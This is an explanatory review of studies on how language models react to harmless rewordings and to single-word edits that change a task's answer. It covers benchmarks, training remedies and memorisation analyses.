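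Balanced training lowered both attack rates compared with ordinary training, for both models on MNLI and QQP, with little change in accuracy. For BERT on MNLI, the synonym rate fell from 36.6% to 25.7% and the antonym rate from 57.5% to 34.3%. Balanced training protected less well against synonyms than SAFER, and the synonym rate for RoBERTa on QQP fell by only two percentage points. A version that treated the synonym and antonym distances separately, instead of comparing them, gave similar but usually slightly worse results on antonyms.

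These results don't prove that the models understand antonyms better. Chen and colleagues took the antonyms for training and testing from the same dictionary database, and they don't report asking people to label the edited texts. A model could learn to change its answer whenever an unexpected antonym appears, even if the true label is unchanged. This would lower the antonym attack rate but create a new form of over-sensitivity. Antonym edits that don't change the true label, such as the one about going out in bad weather, would be a good test for this.

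The remedy also requires a reliable way to change the label automatically. Chen and colleagues therefore used only tasks that compare two texts, where substituting one antonym often means the texts no longer match. They also tried a dataset of toxic comments, but adding toxic words fooled the models almost 100% of the time, so they could not measure a trade-off.

### Rewritten reviews as training data

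Label-changing edits can be more reliable when people write them than when they come from a dictionary. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used their rewritten film reviews for training as well as testing. When a model trains on both a review and its rewritten version, with opposite labels, the words they share can't predict the label, so the model has to rely on the words that differ. Training on such pairs is the text counterpart of varying a misleading feature.

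Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones, and that training on both largely solved this. Their test measures under-sensitivity, but it contains no harmless edits, so it can't show whether the training made the models over-sensitive.

Reducing under-sensitivity can also worsen over-sensitivity. For example, when Welbl and colleagues trained their model on altered questions, it became less under-sensitive but also worse at questions that did have an answer.

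### Newer methods for large models

Large language models learn partly from reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model is over-sensitive if it prefers an answer merely for being longer or better formatted, and under-sensitive if its score doesn't fall when someone puts a factual error into an answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to reduce both errors.

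A reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that answer A is better than answer B:

P(A is better) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Crome adds two types of pairs to the training data. In one, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in a single respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model must prefer the better version. In the other, two answers are attached to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model should give them equal scores, and each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, whatever their length or style. Srivastava and colleagues then keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

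Both answers in an equal-score pair have become useless, so these pairs are not harmless edits in the usual sense. But they spare developers from having to list in advance which features of style might mislead the model. The pairs in which only one quality changes also keep the model from learning that all differences are unimportant, much as antonyms do in balanced training.

Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The gain on safety questions was up to 13.2%. Crome also did better on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models are stable when the wording changes. The headline results don't measure under-sensitivity separately. It probably affects the RewardBench score, but so do other errors, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from noticing real differences in quality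 and how much from ignoring style.

A more common approach is to train a language model on several wordings of each instruction. Training adjusts each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, up or down. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same instruction led to opposite adjustments. Averaging the adjustments, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

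Sadrieh developed two ways to combine the adjustments so that they cancel out less. Both find the direction in which most wordings shift each parameter and average only the adjustments in that direction. One drops the smallest adjustments beforehand, while the other drops some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training could change all of a model's parameters, the methods nearly halved how much results on a given example varied between wordings, with little loss of accuracy.

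Other methods raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variation. They included simply training on more wordings, penalising a model for giving different answers to them, and making its internal vectors for them more similar.

Sadrieh mainly measures accuracy and variation between wordings, and neither measures under-sensitivity. A model that never changes its answer has the lowest possible variation. High accuracy rules out a model that ignores its input entirely, but a model can score well on ordinary examples and still miss a "not" added to the instruction.

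## Large language models when a question is reworded

Rewording a question usually lowers a large language model's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it changes a larger share of the individual answers. Estimates of that share vary between studies, partly because some rewordings damaged the question and some scoring methods marked right answers wrong.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

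In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote three sets of test questions and gave them to 23 models. The first set, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The second, SQuAD, described earlier, contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The third, AMEGA, asks for written answers about medical cases, which another language model scores out of 50.

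In one version of each set, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and picked a suitable change of structure, such as from active to passive. The Llama model then made that change while keeping the original words. These are the average losses:

| Test set | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
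| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language. But some of the synonyms changed more than the wording. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The Llama model changed the right option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, and a psychology student might not recognise the new versions.

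The correct option is unchanged, so a model that now misses it is over-sensitive by the formula. But the question has also become harder, even though the Llama model was instructed to preserve technical terms. Kostić and colleagues don't report having people check or answer the new questions, so we don't know how much of the 7.7-point drop people would also have shown.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

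*Brittlebench*, which a team mostly at Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October, covers four kinds of edit:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, or delete, split or merge words.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, by changing its vocabulary, its structure or both.

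The next table gives results for five of the eight models. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful edit of that kind, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, so a typical edit did less damage.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
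| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits hurt the two commercial models about as much as the open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Paraphrasing hurt GPT-5 far more than it hurt any other model, but GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it might do better in normal use.

For the other seven models, paraphrasing lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, even when GPT-4o changed only the vocabulary. The drop in Kostić and colleagues' test was 7.7 points, which suggests that their synonyms were unusually disruptive. The *Brittlebench* team raises another possible reason for the difference, that GPT-4o made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

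A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly tied models counted as a change. When the prompt contained no examples, the rank correlation with the original order (1 would mean no change) was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Kostić and colleagues found that the order of their 23 models barely changed on MMLU but was less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA.

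### Separating hard questions from awkward wordings

*Brittlebench* also splits the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from their wording. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

brittleness = (average variance between wordings of the same question) ÷ (total variance)

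Suppose a model answers two questions in ten wordings each. It gets the first right every time and the second right five times. The average scores for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.0625 between questions. The variance between wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average. The two variances add up to 0.1875, so brittleness is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or 67%.

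By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the percentage can be high even when few answers change. If a model gets 99 of 100 questions right in every wording and the last one right in half of the wordings, its brittleness is 50%, although the wording matters for only one question.

These percentages are also upper limits on the effect of wording. The team ran each prompt once, so the percentages include any answers that would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated.

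### Fifty changed answers and a level score

The *perturber* edit mentioned earlier replaces a word with one that people often confuse with it, such as "of" with "off". On 1,172 school science questions, it changed about 50 answers on each model but lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 percentage points, or about 10 questions. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, about 30 answers became wrong and 20 became right.

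In one case, a model correctly chose wind when asked which option is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when "of the following" was changed to "off the following". In another case, extra spaces between words changed a model's example of an opaque object from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

These flips are a preview of a larger study, and the models are not named. A program took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one out. This scoring method can exaggerate sensitivity.

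Different models can fail on different edits. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for small edits to MMLU questions that change one model's answers but not those of others. The edits lowered accuracy by 38 to 44 points for the three target models, but by at most 10 points for models that played no part in the search. Like the searches against BERT, this measures the worst case. Some of the edits, particularly those that made Qwen3.5-9B answer incorrectly, also damaged key technical terms.

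### Reworded arithmetic

The highest flip rates come from Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, who edited 677 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. In about half of them they changed the characters' names. In the rest they changed the format of a number, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table gives the share of all problems that a model got right before the edit and wrong after it:

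| Model | Names | Number format | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with other results. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded whole GSM8K problems in *Same Question, Different Answers*, and the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 91.0% to 84.8%. Scoring may explain part of the gap. If Han and colleagues compared answers strictly, they would have marked "18 dollars" wrong where the expected answer was "18". A model is more likely to give that reply when the problem spells out "dollars".

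Han and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the failures. A language model processes text in layers, and a method called the logit lens turns the state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the predictions for the original and edited problems first differed, on average, at layer 9.1 when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. The other two models showed the same pattern.

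In the problems that flipped, the difference was also more likely to keep growing from layer to layer. This growth predicts failure only modestly. Given one problem that flipped and one that didn't, choosing by this growth would identify the flipped one at best 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The researchers then copied internal values from the run on the original problem into the run on the edited one, one layer at a time. For Llama-3-8B, this restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures, so the error often passed through a particular layer. It worked in only 3 of 60 failures for Mistral-7B and in none for Qwen2.5-7B, where the cause seems to be more spread out. The best lasting adjustment to each model fixed only 12.2% of Llama-3-8B's failures, 7.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 5.2% of Mistral-7B's.

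### Rigid scoring and vague prompts

Some researchers think that models look more sensitive than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and format but not the question itself. They compared two ways of scoring the answers. The traditional way uses the probabilities of the options or looks for matching words. Word matching can give "Fifty years" only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years". The other way is to ask a language model whether the answer is right.

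Under traditional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring.

However, an average can stay steady while individual answers flip between right and wrong, and their own data contain many such flips. Three people graded answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets, with one model answering each question in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The chance that a single change of template flips an answer must be lower, because these figures count a question if even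 one of the 12 templates changed the outcome.

Vague prompts are another source of apparent sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts, which contain no instructions, with prompts that name the task and the possible labels. It tested only Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. After a minimal prompt, the models often gave each label a probability below 1 in 1,000 and favored other kinds of text. Picking the more probable of two such unlikely labels is close to random, so a trivial change can reverse the choice.

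Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% on MMLU across ten minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. Across ten prompts that gave instructions, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On other tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, instructions sometimes made results worse. Adding two worked examples per label helped more consistently.

These criticisms don't apply equally to every study. The *perturber* flips depend on comparing the probabilities of options, as does the traditional scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The *Brittlebench* prompts included an instruction to reply with the letter of an option, so they were not vague in Pecher and colleagues' sense. In Kostić and colleagues' SQuAD results, synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by an average of 4.2 points when only exact matches counted, but by 1.8 points on a score that compares meanings.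 The meaning-based score may also give some credit to wrong answers, so the true drop could be between the two figures.

### What remains after the corrections

Faghih and colleagues avoided several of these problems. The 13 models they tested answered in their own words and always picked the most likely next word. For factual questions, at least three of four language models had to agree on each answer's grade. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, about eight for a typical GSM8K problem.

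They then compared the result on the original question with the most common result across its wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the two differ. Here it is for four of the models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
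| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 12.1% |

On the factual questions, an answer could count as right, wrong or "not attempted", so a mismatch may only mean that a model switched between a wrong answer and "I don't know". Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only about 1% of the questions right, so very few of its changes can have involved a right answer.

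Poor paraphrases also explain some of the mismatches. When GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase of the GSM8K problems, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3 8B, it fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. So perhaps a third to a half of the two stronger models' mismatches came from poor paraphrases, while the weaker model's mismatches mostly reflected real sensitivity to rewording.

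After these corrections, rewording changed GPT-4.1's usual result on about 2% of school arithmetic problems and roughly 9% to 14% of factual questions. Random variation could account for much of the 2%. The factual figures may be somewhat too high, since Faghih and colleagues report the stricter check only for the arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

### Did the rewordings keep the meaning?

The studies checked their edits with very different care:

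| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues | Instructions to the model that wrote the edits | No human check reported |
| Han and colleagues | Removal of pairs that the edit made ambiguous | 677 pairs kept |
| *perturber* | A language model, on edits of six texts | 67% had the same meaning, on average over the everyday edits |
| *Brittlebench* | A language model on samples of every edit, and three experts on the four riskiest kinds | 99.8% kept all the crucial information |
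| Faghih and colleagues | Two models on every paraphrase, and five people on about 1,250 | People agreed with the models on 92% to 98% |

The *Brittlebench* team asked whether the edited question still had the same expected answer and contained everything needed to find it. This test is close to the definition of a meaning-preserving edit, and a question with a typo can easily pass it. The *perturber* judge applied a stricter test by comparing overall meaning, but some of its decisions were still odd, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

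A small share of bad paraphrases can affect many questions when a test uses several paraphrases of each. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the paraphrases. If all of those were faulty and were spread randomly across problems, nearly half of the problems with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues also report how often any two wordings of a question led to different results, which was 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. Bad paraphrases could account for much of that figure. They affect the mismatch rate less, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common result.

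Paraphrases that cause failures are not easy to tell from harmless ones by their form. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a test with a small Qwen model, the two kinds were about equally long and grammatically complex.

### Larger models and explicit reasoning

Larger models are usually more stable, though not on every task. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest to 4.1% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA.

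Kostić and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on MMLU, where larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). But the smallest models had few points above chance to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A fairer comparison divides each model's loss by its margin above guessing. Qwen3-4B lost 24% of its margin and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 16%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 21% and Llama-3.3-70B lost 17%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points even without this adjustment.

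Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. It made the Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent, but many of their answers still changed. In the *Brittlebench* tests, the most harmful word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

The benefit of reasoning may depend on the model and the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive. Larger models in a family tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones.

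Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six of seven models then got more questions right, but mainly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 answered 12.3% of questions correctly, up from 9.2%, but the share it got wrong rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones have been narrower. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, published in October 2026, describes a test of four models on dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. Two judges had to approve each of 262 rewordings, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they inspected. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often any model put the living being first. This result is an average, so changes in individual choices may have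 cancelled out.

Ok and colleagues did count individual answers when they tested newer GPT models, and reordering the options clearly made a difference only for GPT-6 Luna. But their test did not change the wording of the questions, so it is only indirect evidence of how these models handle synonyms or paraphrases.

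## Large language models when one word changes the task

Large language models sometimes give the usual answer to a familiar problem even when a changed word has made that answer wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let the contestant switch to the third. Switching doubles the chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

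This is under-sensitivity, which the rewordings in the last section could not reveal.

### Fifty programming problems

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (July 2025), Ismailov and Asanova looked for this failure in 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each prompt contained a description of the task and the first lines of a Python program, including the name of the function to write. They edited the descriptions in three ways, with up to ten edits on top of one another:

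- Deletion removed 10% of the words at each step.
- Jargon replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- Flips reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min".

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words for the jargon and the flips. The function kept its descriptive name in half of the prompts and had the neutral name "solved" in the other half.

Three of the models were ordinary ones (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three were reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Ismailov and Asanova ran the resulting programs on LeetCode's tests for the original problems. These are the approximate shares that still passed:

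| Edit | Function name visible | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flips | 46% | 34% |

With the names visible, about 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the description was removed. This is close to the models' pass rate without edits, which was 85% to 92%. After flips, 54% of programs failed the original tests, and Ismailov and Asanova count these as adapting to the new task.

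The deletion result is not under-sensitivity in the usual sense, because the original program may still be the best guess when most of a description is missing, particularly if the function's name reveals the task. The only better reply would be to ask for the missing text, but the prompts required code. The descriptions may also have kept more words than the 90% figure suggests. Ismailov and Asanova describe each step as removing 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of the original words after ten steps.

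### Why failing the old tests doesn't prove adaptation

The experiment's main weakness is that a program can fail the original tests without solving the new task. Suppose a flip turns "find the largest sum" into "find the smallest sum". A program that finds the smallest sum fails the old tests, but so does one that crashes, and the experiment counts both as adapted. The share of correct adaptations could therefore be well below 54%. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge this and recommend new tests for every edited problem.

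A program that still passes the original tests after the edit can also be correct. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". After "characters" became "phonemes" or "morphemes", all six models still split the text at its spaces. This was arguably still correct, because changing the name of the units doesn't change the number of runs between spaces in a written text.

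The 54% is also an average over as many as ten flips. For most of the ordinary models, fewer than 30% of programs passed by the tenth flip, so the share that changed after a single flip was probably lower than 54%.

Reasoning made no clear difference to the flips. Ismailov and Asanova tested the reasoning models only with function names hidden. In that condition, the reasoning models' programs passed the original tests 1.6 percentage points more often than the ordinary models' programs, a difference that is not statistically significant. The difference for jargon was significant, at 4.0 points, but the correct answer is least clear for jargon.

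In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fixed the problem with the tests by starting from the solution instead of the description. They changed one element of the solution's logic, generated a description to match, and ran the new solution on new tests. Four programmers reviewed every pair of original and rewritten tasks. They judged 91% of the rewritten tasks in a simpler set (MBPP+) and 79% in a harder one (BigCodeBench) to be about as difficult as the originals.

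The researchers then combined the loss of accuracy with the similarity between a model's new program and the old solution:

index = (average similarity to the old solution) × (1 − accuracy on new tasks ÷ accuracy on old tasks)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and the average similarity is 0.6, the index is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. If accuracy rises, the index is zero.

On the simpler tasks, the index fell from 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to zero for the largest, while the programs' similarity to the old solutions often stayed high or rose. The larger models were reusing old code and changing only the part that needed to change. On the harder tasks, even the largest model's index stayed clearly above zero. An index of zero doesn't rule out individual failures, because new successes can cancel them out.

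### Both kinds of edit on the same logic problems

A model that fails on an altered problem might do badly on any altered problem. To test this, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, made edits of both kinds to the same set of logic problems. They translated each problem into symbols and changed one logical operator, for example "or" to "and". A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then calculated whether the answer had changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the affected sentence in English, and people checked a sample.

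The next table covers FOLIO, a set of problems in which a conclusion can be true, false or uncertain. The middle columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a single edit. The last column shows how often the model still gave the old answer when the edit changed the correct one.

| Model | Edit kept the answer | Edit changed the answer | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | 36% |
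| Gemma 3 4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 16% |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23% |

Every model lost more accuracy when the edit changed the answer, so the edited wording can't fully explain the losses. But the last column overstates how often models stuck with the old answer. With three labels, an altered problem has only two possible wrong answers, and one of them is the old answer, so about half of the wrong answers would match it by chance. Thatikonda and colleagues tested the share against thresholds of 10% and 5%, but chance matches alone could exceed either one. They attribute Qwen3 4B's losses to difficulty with the new problems, since it seldom gave the old answer. The percentages also imply that the column is based on only 69 altered problems.

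The pattern was weaker in a second set of problems, about the order of objects such as books on a shelf. Gemma 3 27B lost 13 points when the answer changed and gained 3 when it didn't. Qwen3 4B lost less than one point either way and gave the old answer to only 3% of the altered problems.

The models were over-sensitive too. After one harmless edit, Gemma 3 27B's overall accuracy on FOLIO rose from 81.2% to 82.1%, but 16% of its results on the edited problems switched between right and wrong.

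### Contradictory and equivalent questions

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, applied both kinds of edit to questions about long texts. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once with the same meaning and once with a contradictory meaning. Because some of the contradictory questions had no answer in the text, the models could reply "I don't know". These are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages:

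| Model | Old answer to contradictory question | Correct on original question | Correct on equivalent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37% | 65% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 34% | 57% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 64% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 69% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 71% | 62% |

Models that kept the old answer more often also tended to be more robust to harmless rewording. Across the eight models, the correlation between the share of old answers and the change in accuracy after rewording is about 0.8. A test with only equivalent questions would have ranked Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 near the top.

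Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. Fang and colleagues call their measure "exact match", but for several models it is higher than F1. Phi-4, for example, scored 57% on the original questions, with an F1 of 33%. A strict exact match score cannot exceed F1, because an exactly matching answer also gets full F1. The measure probably accepts any reply that contains the expected phrase. If so, "It was not Dubai" would count as the old answer "Dubai", and models that give long replies would score high in every column.

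The models gave the original answers to contradictory questions and lost accuracy on equivalent ones, which Fang and colleagues interpret as signs that the models had memorised the test. Neither sign is conclusive, because a model can know a fact from Wikipedia without having seen the test question, and models also lose accuracy on reworded questions for other reasons. Fang and colleagues also don't report having people check that the contradictory questions had different answers from the originals.

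### One changed number in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, edited school arithmetic problems to test whether models calculate an answer or recall it. They had noticed that small versions of DeepSeek-R1 could solve some of these problems without writing down any reasoning. For each model and language, they took the problems the model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts. They then either changed one number in each problem or paraphrased it without changing the numbers.

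A model that recalls the answer should repeat it after the number changes, and may fail when the wording does. A model that calculates should do the opposite. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, again over ten attempts per problem:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a changed number, no reasoning | 32% | 37% |
| Old answer after a changed number, with reasoning | 20% | 22% |
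| Correct after a paraphrase, no reasoning | 81% | 83% |
| Correct after a paraphrase, with reasoning | 99% | 92% |

Reasoning therefore reduced both errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly calculated them.

The remaining under-sensitivity is smaller than it looks. About 10% of the number changes left the correct answer the same. If the model got all of those right, it repeated the old answer on only about 11% of the English problems whose answer had changed. A problem also counted if just one of ten attempts gave the old answer, so the rate per attempt was probably lower still.

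### When the old method no longer works

Changing a number usually leaves the method of solution intact. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, compared such edits with equally small ones that require a new method. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Every edit changed the answer. The table shows accuracy on the originals and on both versions:

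| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two reasoning models handled the same-method edits almost as well as the originals, so they were not simply repeating known answers. The losses in the last column are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues also deliberately made the new problems more difficult.

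The researchers read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation of the original problem. With only 20 cases, the true figure for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%.

One of the problems asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and the second speaker must have sat next to both of the others, which lowers the chance to 1/36. In one reply, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the new condition with the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the altered problem in half of 20 further attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes on that problem to using the old condition.

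In such cases, a model does not always give the old answer. When another edit asked for the smallest solution instead of all solutions, o1-mini sometimes solved the new equation correctly but listed both solutions. For most of the 18 models, the old answer made up less than 10% of the errors on new-method problems. Counting only old answers would therefore miss many such failures.

A later test suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder. The 23 models tested lost 22% of their accuracy on average, but GPT-5 only went from 28 to 26 correct answers on one set of 30 problems and stayed at 100% on another.

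### Models from 2026

Results from 2026 vary greatly by model and kind of problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares trick riddles with versions without the trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 99% of the trick riddles right but only 30% of the plain ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 91% to 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 98% to 91%. Most of the models kept giving clever answers where the obvious one was correct.

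The most recent evidence comes from Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, published in October. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable version and one made impossible by a changed value or assumption. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and they weren't warned that a problem might be faulty.

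Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their combined 90 (13%). Among slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 and Sonnet 5 only 3. Ability to solve valid problems doesn't fully explain these differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones.

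The rate of under-sensitivity depends on the problems, even for the same group of models. On 20 simpler pairs about standard topics, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 23 of 60 faults (38%). No single rate describes current models, and the best late-2026 models can avoid under-sensitivity entirely on one careful test.

### Memory or a presumed typing error

Most of these researchers suspect that the model has memorised the familiar problem, having seen it many times in training, and so repeats the familiar answer or method even when a word has changed. A rival explanation is that the model detects the change but treats it as the user's mistake, and answers the question it infers the user meant.

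The clearest sign of memorisation in Huang and colleagues' results comes from MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model. On problems from the training set of the MATH dataset, its accuracy fell from 32% to 7% after edits that changed the numbers but not the method of solution. A model that had learned the method would have coped with those edits. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was 5% before the edits and 8% after.

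This evidence is weaker for stronger models. When problems were edited to require a new method, o1-mini lost 15 points on those from the training part and 17 on those from the test part. But both parts are public, so its training data could have included either.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. For every 100 errors that the large commercial models had made on new-method problems, this fixed 24 to 40 and caused 18 to 40 new ones. Seeing the old solution can therefore cause the failure. The models are less likely to have treated the edit as a typing error here, because the prompt presents the two versions as separate problems.

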